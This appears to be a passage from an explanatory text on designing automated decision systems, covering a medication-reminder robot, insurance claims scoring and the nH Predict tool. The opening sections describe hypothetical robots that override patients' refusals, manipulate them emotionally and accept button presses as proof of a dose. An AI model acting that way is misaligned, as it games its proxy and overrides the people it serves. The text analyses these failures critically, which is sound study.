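A simpler design would reward the robot for every dose the patient takes. Suppose a dose earns 1 point and each reminder has a one in ten chance of persuading her. Ten reminders bring the chance that she takes it to 65 per cent, and 22 bring it to 90 per cent. The robot loses no points for reminding her again, so it keeps going. If telling her that her daughter will be upset works better, the robot learns to do that too. And if it counts a dose whenever she presses a button, she can stop the reminders by pressing the button without taking the pill.

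The obvious remedy is to subtract points when the robot intrudes on her autonomy. The table shows how many times it would remind her under three penalties.

| Penalty for each reminder | Dose worth 1 point | Dose worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | until she takes it | until she takes it |
| 0.2 | never | until she takes it |
| 0.02 for the first, 0.04 for the second, and so on | 4 times | 49 times |

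A fixed penalty for each reminder works badly because if the benefit of one reminder outweighs the penalty, so does the benefit of the next. A rising penalty eventually stops the robot, but the robot will press harder when the dose is more valuable. With any such penalty, the robot will override a refusal if the medicine is important enough.

Weighing the burden of another reminder against its medical benefit may be reasonable when a patient keeps forgetting her medication, since she would probably want more reminders for insulin than for vitamins. It is wrong when she has understood the risk and decided not to take it. If the robot can't tell forgetting from refusal, adjusting the weights won't solve the problem. A hard constraint, such as a maximum of two reminders before it asks a nurse to talk to her, at least limits the harm when the robot misjudges her.

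Another reply keeps one objective but does not maximise it. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may eventually need only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means choosing an option that is good enough. It claims that this duty gives the same answer as the Andersons' duties in their care example. A robot with this aim would have less reason to give the 49th reminder. But someone would have to decide how much welfare is enough, and a robot held to a high standard would still override many refusals.

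### Limiting damage within an allowed loss

Designers can also limit how much task performance a robot may give up to avoid doing harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) tested this in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*. In one simulation, a robot has to push a box to a target as quickly as possible, and it dirties a rug if it pushes the box over the rug. The original objective doesn't include the rug.

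The robot first works out how well it could do its task if nothing else mattered. It then picks the least damaging policy that stays within an allowed loss from that best performance. The researchers call this allowed loss slack. Suppose the direct way across the rug takes 40 seconds and the way round takes 45. With 15 per cent slack, the robot can take up to 46 seconds, so it goes round. With 10 per cent, it can take only 44 seconds, so it crosses the rug, however valuable the rug is.

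The robot learns what counts as damage from people's approval, corrections or demonstrations, or by exploring. The method reduced side effects, but the different kinds of feedback biased what the robot learned to avoid. For example, a robot that learns by watching someone may treat anything the person happened not to do as harmful.

This approach is better suited to protecting rugs than to respecting patients' refusals, because it puts the task first. Suppose a reminder robot could get patients to take 95 per cent of their doses by pressing them, or 70 per cent by accepting refusals. With an allowed loss of 10 per cent, it would have to reach 85.5 per cent, so it would still press them. For medicine it makes more sense to limit the intrusion first and then get as many doses taken as that limit allows. Somebody also has to choose the allowed loss, as with priority orderings in driving software.

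### Whose judgement the robot learns

The hospital rule came from four training cases. The verdicts were based on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the judgement of the project's ethicist. The rule gave what the researchers considered the right answer in the remaining 14 cases. That is a good result for so little data, but all 18 cases involve the same kind of dilemma, with two actions and three duties.

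Anderson and Anderson later checked rules from several domains with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the software's choices with an ethicist's. Patients may disagree with the ethicist, especially about when a robot should report them.

The choice of duties matters as much as the verdicts. The hospital program omitted justice, which may be harmless for one doctor with one patient. In a care home, a nurse who comes to one resident can't be with another, and a robot that scored only harm, benefit and autonomy for the person in front of it would ignore the effect on other residents. The software can prompt for a missing duty when two verdicts contradict each other, but it can't detect a duty that never appears in its cases.

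The Andersons say that machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. This limit is admirably strict, but someone has to recognise the disagreement in advance, and Wang's hard choices are difficult to detect from scores. Chen, Arkin and colleagues take the opposite course in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*. They give a robot cases from several ethical theories because no single theory is generally accepted. The robot can then draw on more than one view of a refusal, but it still has to choose one action when those views conflict.

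### Robots that act on reasons or virtues

Researchers have recently tried to make robots respond to reasons as well as reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulated delivery robot that must cross a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge or fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot rescues them.

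The robot learns rules that connect a fact to an obligation, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them". If it ignores a drowning person, a moral judge (a program in the experiments) gives it the reason it should have acted, and the robot adds the corresponding rule. It can also learn which of two obligations comes first when it can't meet both. One part of the software blocks forbidden actions. Another, trained by reward, carries out rescues, so the robot still uses optimisation to decide how to act once the rules have determined what it must do.

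A reminder robot could work in the same way, treating a clear refusal as a reason to stop and the danger of a missed insulin dose as a reason to call a nurse. Staff could read these reasons and correct them one at a time, which is much easier than working out what is wrong with a weight of 1.5.

A robot's reasons can be readable and still be bad. Dargasz writes that a robot that has learned to put rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. Many people would disagree. She also discusses whether the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A rule that counts any risk of harm as a reason to call a nurse would not distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 90 per cent one.

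Virtue ethics starts from character, so a virtuous robot would need stable habits, such as patience and honesty, that persist when incentives change. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) set out a research plan for building such systems but report no experiments. One method they recommend gives the learner a template of virtuous behaviour and reduces its reward when it departs from the template.

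Suppose the template accepts 90 per cent of refusals, and the penalty is the square of the robot's departure from that proportion, with a weight of 1. If pressing a patient gains 0.1 points on average, the robot accepts 85 per cent of refusals. If pressing gains 1 point, it accepts 40 per cent. A large enough incentive overrides the template, just as it overrode the autonomy penalty, because the robot is still maximising one number. Ghasemi and Crowley recognise the problem and ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward. They also propose a filter that enforces non-negotiable rules before any other part of the system chooses an action. Respect for a competent refusal could be one of those rules.

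### Reminders in people's homes

Many devices that remind people to take medicine at home are far simpler. A typical automatic pill dispenser sounds an alarm when a dose is due and alerts a relative if nobody has taken it after a set time. Because it follows a fixed rule rather than optimising an objective, it can't remind someone more often than its settings allow. But it also can't tell whether the person has refused the dose or is asleep, and it treats a missed vitamin like a missed heart drug unless someone has set them up differently.

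ElliQ, Intuition Robotics' companion robot for older people who live alone, uses large language models to hold conversations. The company hasn't published a rule for weighing a refusal against the harm of a missed dose, so outsiders can't tell whether any optimisation is involved. A robot that converses freely can pressure someone in many more ways than Nao could with its few options, and the maker has to decide which of them the robot may use after someone clearly refuses.

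## Automated intake of insurance claims

Claims intake covers the steps from a customer's first report to the decision on how to handle the claim. When a homeowner reports storm damage, the insurer's software may pay at once, pass the claim to an employee or send it to a fraud investigator. Much like the care robot, the software chooses between settling a matter itself and calling in a person.

The customer reports the loss by phone or through an app, and the software records what happened, when, and how much money the customer wants. It then checks whether the policy was in force that day, whether it covers that kind of damage, and whether the loss exceeds the deductible (the part of a loss that customers pay themselves). Fixed rules are enough for most of this. After that, the software scores the claim and uses the scores to decide where to send it.

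| Score | What the insurer wants to know | What a model typically learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | whether the claimant is lying | claims that past investigators marked as fraudulent |
| Complexity | how much expert work the claim needs | how long similar claims took, and who handled them |
| Cost | what a fair settlement would be | what the insurer paid on similar claims |

Each entry in the last column is a proxy for the one beside it. If an insurer used to underpay for roofs, a model trained on those payments will underestimate the cost of roofs.

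Insurers call a claim "no touch" if software pays it without an employee, "low touch" if it needs a brief look and "high touch" if it needs real scrutiny. Automating the easy claims can save insurers time. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reports that some insurance tasks that took 30 to 60 minutes now take two or three. Customers also benefit from faster payment, especially if they have no heating until the money arrives.

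### When a claim is worth investigating

Suppose an investigation costs $200 and always uncovers fraud if there is any. On a $5,000 claim with a probability *p* of fraud, it saves the insurer 5,000*p* dollars on average. If the insurer counts only its own money, it should investigate whenever

5,000*p* > 200

which means whenever *p* is above 4 per cent. Among claimants right at that threshold, 24 out of 25 are honest. They wait while the insurer checks them, but the formula doesn't count their waiting.

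Now suppose the delay does $300 worth of harm to an honest claimant. The condition becomes

5,000*p* > 200 + 300(1 − *p*)

and the threshold rises to about 9.4 per cent. The change matters for claims that score between the two thresholds. Take 1,000 claims with a 6 per cent chance of fraud. By investigating them all, the insurer spends $200,000 and avoids paying $300,000 to fraudsters, so it gains $100,000. The 940 honest claimants lose $282,000 between them.

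| Harm of delay to an honest claimant | Threshold | Honest claimants per fraudster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | 24 |
| $300 | 9.4% | 9.6 |
| $1,000 | 20% | 4 |
| $3,000 | 40% | 1.5 |

No single row suits every claimant, because someone who can pay a roofer from savings loses little by waiting a month, while someone who can't may have water coming through the ceiling. The thresholds also assume that investigators make no mistakes. If they catch only half the fraud, the first two thresholds roughly double, to 8 and 17.9 per cent.

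Honest customers pay for undetected fraud through higher premiums, as insurers point out, but the formula already includes that cost. The $5,000 is the same sum whether it comes from shareholders or from other customers. The formula does omit deterrence. If each investigation discourages another $100 of fraud, the threshold falls from 9.4 to about 7.5 per cent.

The formula also ignores how many people share a loss. If a million customers split the $300,000 of fraud in the example, each pays 30 cents, but an investigation costs each of the 940 honest claimants $300. Anyone who thinks a large loss to a few people is worse than a tiny loss to many has a reason to set the threshold higher than the formula suggests.

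A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that quick payment helps most claimants. Suppose everybody used to wait 10 days for an employee to look at their claim. With automated intake, 85 in 100 are paid at once and 15 wait 30 days. The fair comparison is with the old system, and the average wait has fallen from 10 days to 4.5. But 15 people now wait three times as long as before. Every customer could expect shorter waits over the years if the delays fell at random, but if the software keeps delaying the same people, they are worse off so that others can be paid sooner.

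### Lemonade's claims bot

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells home and pet cover through an app, is known for its speed. Its customers report claims to a chatbot called AI Jim. The company boasted that in December 2016 the bot took three seconds to check a claim for a stolen coat against the policy, run 18 anti-fraud algorithms and send payment instructions to the bank. Lemonade hasn't published what those algorithms predict or what thresholds they use, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the company gives to wrongly delaying a claim compared with paying a fraudulent one.

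In May 2021, Lemonade wrote on Twitter that its AI could "pick up non-verbal cues" of fraud in the videos that claimants have to record (Vanian, 2021). Many readers took this to mean that software was judging people's faces. Experts told the news site Vice that systems that are supposed to detect emotions are unreliable and inherently biased (Claims Journal, 2021). Lemonade deleted the thread two days after posting it.

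Lemonade then denied using physical or personal features to reject claims, and said "non-verbal cues" was "a bad choice of words" (PropertyCasualty360, 2021). It said the phrase referred to facial recognition, which it used to flag claims that one person had submitted under several identities, and that human investigators then reviewed them. It also said that it didn't use emotion recognition and that AI "never" declined claims automatically.

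If this is accurate, the difference matters a good deal. When facial recognition wrongly matches two people, an investigator can check the match against documents, but nobody can check whether a claimant looked nervous because she was lying or because her house had just flooded.

The word "never" is harder to accept, because Lemonade had told investors in the prospectus for its 2020 share sale that AI Jim handled about a third of claims from start to finish, paying or declining them without human intervention. Both statements could be true if the automatic refusals followed fixed rules, for example when a loss was below the deductible. Customers who read that AI never declines claims would probably not have guessed that exception. By 2024 the company reported automating more than half of its claims. Readers can't tell from that figure how many of those claims were as simple as a stolen coat,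 or how long the other customers waited.

Lemonade's posts were advertising, so they are weak evidence of what the software did, but better evidence of what the company was proud of. KTVZ notes that Lemonade, then valued at $5 billion, had raised money largely by presenting itself as AI-powered. According to Carlton Fields, a law firm, the complaint in a later lawsuit quotes Lemonade as saying that its process helps lower its operating costs and loss ratios (the share of premiums an insurer pays out in claims). Raizner Law, a firm that represents claimants, quotes a deleted post in which Lemonade said its loss ratio had fallen from 368 per cent in early 2017 to 71 per cent in early 2021.

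Most of that fall in the loss ratio may have had nothing to do with fraud. A new insurer has few customers, so a couple of house fires can push its ratio very high, and a ratio of 368 per cent would have bankrupted the company if it had continued. But the loss ratio would be a dangerous objective for claims software, because refusing an honest $5,000 claim lowers it as much as refusing a fraudulent one of the same size.

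In the lawsuit, customers alleged that Lemonade had collected their facial data from the videos without proper permission. They relied mainly on an Illinois law that requires written consent for such collection. In 2022, Lemonade agreed to a $4 million settlement, which compensated people for the use of their facial data but did not resolve whether the fraud checks had treated anyone unfairly.

### Huskey v. State Farm

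Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States. They allege that the company's automated screening puts Black customers through more checks and longer delays than white customers, and they set out their evidence in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. By her account, she heard nothing for over a month, and an adjuster then refused to inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after she filed, State Farm agreed to pay for interior repairs only. Meanwhile the roof leaked into her kitchen and two bathrooms.

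In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering off Wynn's home and three attached ones. She and a white neighbour, also insured with State Farm, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn says the company asked her for documents, estimates and inspections that it didn't ask of the neighbour, and that her claim took about three months longer. She counts at least 50 contacts with employees over eight months. The shared storm, street and insurer rule out many innocent explanations, but this is only one pair of claims, and interior damage can differ between adjoining houses.

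The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov. It covered 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | White | Black | Odds of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% | below 5% |
| Request for extra documents | 46% | 64% | below 1% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | below 10% |

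The gap in requests for documents is the most convincing. Given the sample sizes, the true gap is roughly between 9 and 27 percentage points. The gap in quick payment could be between 1 and 17 points. The categories in the third row overlap, because the complaint compares "three or more" contacts with "one-to-three", and exactly three would belong to both groups.

State Farm (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the survey's dividing lines arbitrary and objected that nothing showed the pollsters had controlled for anything except race. The objection about controls is fair, because Black and white customers may differ in the age of their houses, the kind of damage or the size of their claims, any of which could lead to more paperwork.

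However, such differences would have to be large to explain the whole gap in the survey. Suppose State Farm asks for extra documents on 30 per cent of simple claims and 70 per cent of complex ones, whatever the customer's race. To produce the gap, 40 per cent of white customers' claims and 85 per cent of Black customers' claims would have to be complex. A smaller difference could still account for part of the gap.

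The evidence linking the disparity to an algorithm is much weaker. Huskey and Wynn infer the link from State Farm's job advertisements, its privacy notice and its software suppliers. One supplier, Duck Creek, sells a product that sorts claims by predictive modelling or by fixed rules, so even if State Farm used it, there may have been no optimiser involved. The survey measured the whole process, including what employees did, and a human adjuster declined to look at the outside of Huskey's roof. The plaintiffs answer that a warning from the software makes employees more suspicious. If that is right, the software's effect would be hard to separate from that of the employees.

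### How a fraud score can confirm itself

The complaint describes a plausible way such software could go wrong. It quotes the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, which told regulators, "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate."

Suppose two groups of customers each file 1,000 claims, and 40 in each group are fraudulent. For historical reasons, investigators check 300 randomly chosen claims from the first group and 150 from the second. On average they find 12 frauds in the first and 6 in the second. If engineers treat every unchecked claim as honest, their model will predict twice as much fraud in the first group. The insurer then checks that group even more, and the next set of records seems to confirm the prediction.

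The error disappears if engineers divide by the number of claims investigated, since 12 out of 300 and 6 out of 150 are both 4 per cent. This works here because the investigators chose claims at random. In practice, investigators choose claims that already look suspicious, so an insurer would also need to check a small random sample, which delays some honest people whom nobody suspects.

Counting the harm of delay wouldn't fix a score like this. If a claimant's true chance of fraud is 3 per cent and the model estimates it at 10, the insurer will investigate her even at the threshold of 9.4 per cent. As in the Tempe crash, the main fault is in the estimate rather than the threshold. Huskey and Wynn argue that State Farm could cheaply test its results by census tract or by customers' inferred race. Such tests would help more than a new weight, at least until the scores are accurate.

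If accurate scores still sent more Black customers to investigators, the insurer would face a trade-off between catching fraud and spreading the delays evenly.

### What the court has decided

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) allowed one part of the case against State Farm to continue. Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed a claim that State Farm had made the plaintiffs' homes "unavailable", because neither plaintiff had shown that the delay forced her out. She dismissed another because an earlier ruling had held that insurance isn't "financial assistance". Judge Kendall also rejected Huskey's request for an order changing State Farm's practices, because Huskey was no longer a customer.

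The surviving legal claim falls under a section of the Fair Housing Act that bans racial discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. The judge accepted that home insurance is such a service, because lenders require it, and that handling insurance claims is part of that service. The plaintiffs allege disparate impact, meaning that a policy harms one racial group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. They must eventually show a statistical disparity and a specific policy that caused it.

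Kendall found all three plausible. She had to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at that stage, so her ruling isn't a finding that State Farm discriminated. State Farm denies that it did. When Huskey first sued, the company told Courthouse News that it was committed to treating all customers fairly and to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously".

The case then stalled over whether any of the alleged tools existed. In February 2024 another judge, Sunil Harjani, noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reproduces his order, in which he told the parties to begin by identifying the tools. Harjani found the plaintiffs' request for evidence too broad and State Farm's proposal too narrow, because a search for "machine learning"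 alone might miss simpler algorithms.

In April 2024 the court suspended the plaintiffs' demands for documents from seven other companies, including Salesforce and Duck Creek. In January 2025 it granted State Farm a protective order and refused most of the plaintiffs' request to force disclosure (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court hadn't decided whether Huskey and Wynn may represent other Black customers.

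More than three years of litigation had not established in public what State Farm's software counts, or whether it optimises anything. According to the complaint, State Farm keeps its claims process confidential on the ground that disclosure would help fraudsters. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the details of a fraud model from the public, but a poor one for hiding them from a court or regulator, which can keep them confidential.

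### American rules

US states are the main insurance regulators and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued it. Regulators use the bulletin to remind insurers that existing bans on unfair claims practices apply to decisions made with AI. They also expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, including those it buys from suppliers. The bulletin doesn't set a threshold for fraud scores or an acceptable error rate.

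NAIC surveys found that 88 per cent of car insurers and 70 per cent of home insurers use AI or plan to, and that 84 per cent of health insurers already use it, IBTimes UK reports. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that nearly a third of the health insurers don't regularly test their models for bias. The share may be different for home insurers, but they have the same incentive not to test for bias.

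In March 2026 regulators in 12 states began testing the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' (NAIC) evaluation tool, a set of standard questions about insurers' AI. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, expect the results to shape later examinations of insurers. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes the tool's four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk systems and the data behind its models. The trial was due to finish at the end of September, and the NAIC planned to adopt a final version in November. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* advises claims managers to prepare for the tool's questions.

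An insurer could answer governance questions very well and still investigate everyone with a fraud score above 4 per cent. To assess the trade-offs in using a fraud score, a regulator would need the threshold, the share of investigated claimants who turned out to be honest, and how long their claims were delayed, broken down by group. The tool is a natural place to ask for these figures.

Insurers have resisted stronger measures. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that trade groups signed a joint letter asking for a voluntary trial. In NAIC minutes, a representative of property insurers says the industry sees no need for a model law, and a commissioner explains that the NAIC can't compel states to use the tool.

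Some proposals address denied claims instead. A Florida bill would have required a human to review every denial, but it failed in the Senate after passing the House. It would have done little for Wynn, whose main complaint is that State Farm made her wait.

Since 2021, Colorado law has prohibited insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates by race and other protected characteristics. The law explicitly covers claims management. Its detailed governance rules applied first to life insurers, and since October 2025 have also applied to car and health insurers. Home insurers must obey the ban but not yet those rules.

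The Colorado law allows a worse outcome for one group if the outcome reasonably reflects real differences in factors such as losses. Applying this test to a fraud score requires knowing how much fraud each group commits, and an insurer that has never checked a random sample of claims doesn't know that.

### European rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An insurer may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. When the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

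An automatic refusal to pay clearly has a significant effect on the claimant. A referral to an investigator is a less clear case because a person makes the final decision, but a delay that leaves the claimant with a leaking roof for a month is significant by ordinary standards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud score if the insurer's staff always follow it.

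The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. In insurance, only systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are classed as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Scoring a home insurance claim for fraud isn't classed as high-risk, so a European homeowner in Wynn's position would have to rely on data protection law, equality law and the ordinary duties of insurers.

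## Predicted length of care in American health insurance

American health insurers often decide whether to pay for care while the patient is still receiving it, whereas home insurers usually decide after the damage has happened. If a health insurer refuses to pay for a nursing facility, or stops paying partway through a stay, the patient can appeal, pay the bill or go home. The most disputed tool in these decisions is nH Predict, which estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital.

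The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. In the traditional programme, the government pays hospitals and doctors for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer must cover at least the same care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts Medicare Advantage membership in 2023 at more than 30 million, over half of those eligible.

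A set payment gives the insurer a reason to avoid waste, as Congress intended, but also a reason to refuse care that a patient needs. Insurers control spending through prior authorisation, under which they must approve a treatment before it starts. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that 95 per cent of members in 2026 have plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after, for example, a broken hip. Traditional Medicare, which rarely requires prior authorisation, paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023.

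### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital on behalf of insurers. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, acquired it in May 2020. The business has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*.

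The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million past patients, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of the industry. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists its estimates:

- how much function the patient will regain
- how much help carers will need to give afterwards
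- the risk of a return to hospital
- the length of stay
- the intensity of therapy
- where similar patients went when they left

Suppose ten similar patients stayed 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 31 days. The average is 17 days, a sensible forecast for the next patient. That forecast helps staff arrange home care or order a shower seat in time, which UnitedHealth Group says is the tool's purpose. But four of the ten stayed longer than 17 days, one of them by two weeks, and the average doesn't show which of the ten the new patient will resemble.

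Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. A doctor has to examine the patient's present condition to apply that test, which can't be decided from the length of other patients' stays.

No public evidence shows that nH Predict ranks options and picks the best one, so it is a forecasting tool rather than an optimiser. Managers can still introduce a single objective later by judging their staff on how closely patients' stays match the forecast.

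### When the forecast becomes a target

naviHealth allegedly did this. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that the company set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a forecast of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours.

A target of keeping the average stay within 1 per cent of the forecast creates more pressure if it applies to each employee than if it applies to the whole company. Suppose the forecast is right on average and individual stays vary around it with a standard deviation of seven days. Across 10,000 patients, the company would meet the target about 98 per cent of the time without influencing any discharges. An employee responsible for 100 patients would meet it only about one time in five. Managers could therefore use the company-wide figure to check the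 forecast, but an employee who wants to meet the target reliably has to influence when patients leave.

Formally, a stay that is too short misses the target as badly as one that is too long, but managers have more reason to complain about the long stay because only it costs the insurer extra money.

The target also uses only one of the tool's six estimates, the number of days, and ignores another, the risk of returning to hospital. A patient who leaves on day 17 and is back in hospital on day 20 therefore counts as a success. Managers could catch that case by adding readmissions to the target, but they would still miss a patient who copes badly at home or whose family pays for the rest of the stay.

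A target can also change later forecasts. If coverage in the example ends on day 17, the four longest stays become 17 days and the average falls to 14.4. If the tool then learns from these shortened stays and staff apply the new figure to ten similar patients, the average falls to 13.2. It keeps falling because staff cut the long stays but don't lengthen the short ones. It isn't publicly known whether naviHealth feeds shortened stays back into its database. If it does, the forecast will look increasingly accurate while becoming a worse guide to how long people need care, much as a fraud score can produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

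### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in Minnesota, and others joined the suit later. The plaintiffs allege that the companies ended coverage by using nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the named families spent around $220,000 of their own money.

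The claim that the algorithm has a "90 per cent error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of denied patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time. On those figures, the 90 per cent rate leaves out about 998 of every 1,000 denied patients because they did not appeal.

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is necessary refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who decides by Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

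The company does acknowledge one use of nH Predict that can affect coverage. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, though the company says they make the final choice of date using their clinical judgement. If each review had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient who had four reviews would face a risk of about 19 per cent. A short forecast that leads to early and frequent reviews could therefore cause some patients to lose coverage, even if every doctor ignored the forecast.

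Reviews are still necessary because Medicare requires periodic assessments and facilities paid by the day have a reason to keep patients too long. The question is how often patients win an appeal and then receive another notice ending their coverage. In a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for that figure and for the average time between the successful appeal and the new notice.

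### What the lawsuit can establish

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two claims based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding who was entitled to more care. The outcome would therefore not establish whether the forecasts were right.

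In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings on care the company expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors. The company doesn't have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left the central dispute, whether the tool determines coverage, for later.

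Without the code, outsiders can't check the forecasts or find out whether shortened stays influence later ones. But the allegation is mainly about how staff were required to use the forecasts, and their pay and disciplinary records are probably better evidence of that than the code.

The two sides also disagree about what the plaintiffs lost. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that customers paid premiums for a promised claims-review process and would not have paid as much if they had known nH Predict would replace it. On this theory, a customer can suffer a loss even if a doctor would have reached the same decision. UnitedHealth wanted to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026),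 at a hearing on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

No plaintiff has yet won the right to represent other patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting it and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar case. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gives the plaintiffs until 15 October to submit expert reports.

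### The inspector general's review

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has published much better figures on denials. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covers 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86 per cent of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95%* (2026).

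The insurers denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed. naviHealth processed half of all requests and denied 14 per cent of them. Insurers denied 11 per cent of the requests they decided themselves, and other contractors denied 9 per cent of theirs. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

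The table applies these rates to 1,000 naviHealth requests. It assumes that people appealed naviHealth's denials as often as everyone else's.

| Outcome | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| Denied | 140 |
| Denied and appealed | about 25 |
| Reversed on appeal | about 24 |
| Denied and never appealed | about 115 |

Between 17 and 99 per cent of the 140 denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 115 unappealed ones were correct. The reversal rate can't narrow that range because the appealed cases aren't a random sample. Families and hospitals probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate would make the denials look worse than they were. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal.

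Even the 17 per cent measures error only if every reversal corrected a mistake. A hospital may send records on appeal that the first reviewer never saw, and an insurer may give in because arguing costs too much. In an earlier review of denials across many kinds of care, the inspector general's experts judged 13 per cent of prior authorisation denials to be wrong, as the American Physical Therapy Association reported (APTA (2022)). That figure is a better measure of error because it includes denials nobody appealed, although it isn't specific to nursing facilities.

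The review is also weak evidence against nH Predict in particular. It examined decisions about admission, whereas Lokken's coverage ended after he had been admitted. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the decisions under review. If that is true, the tool played no direct part in those decisions.

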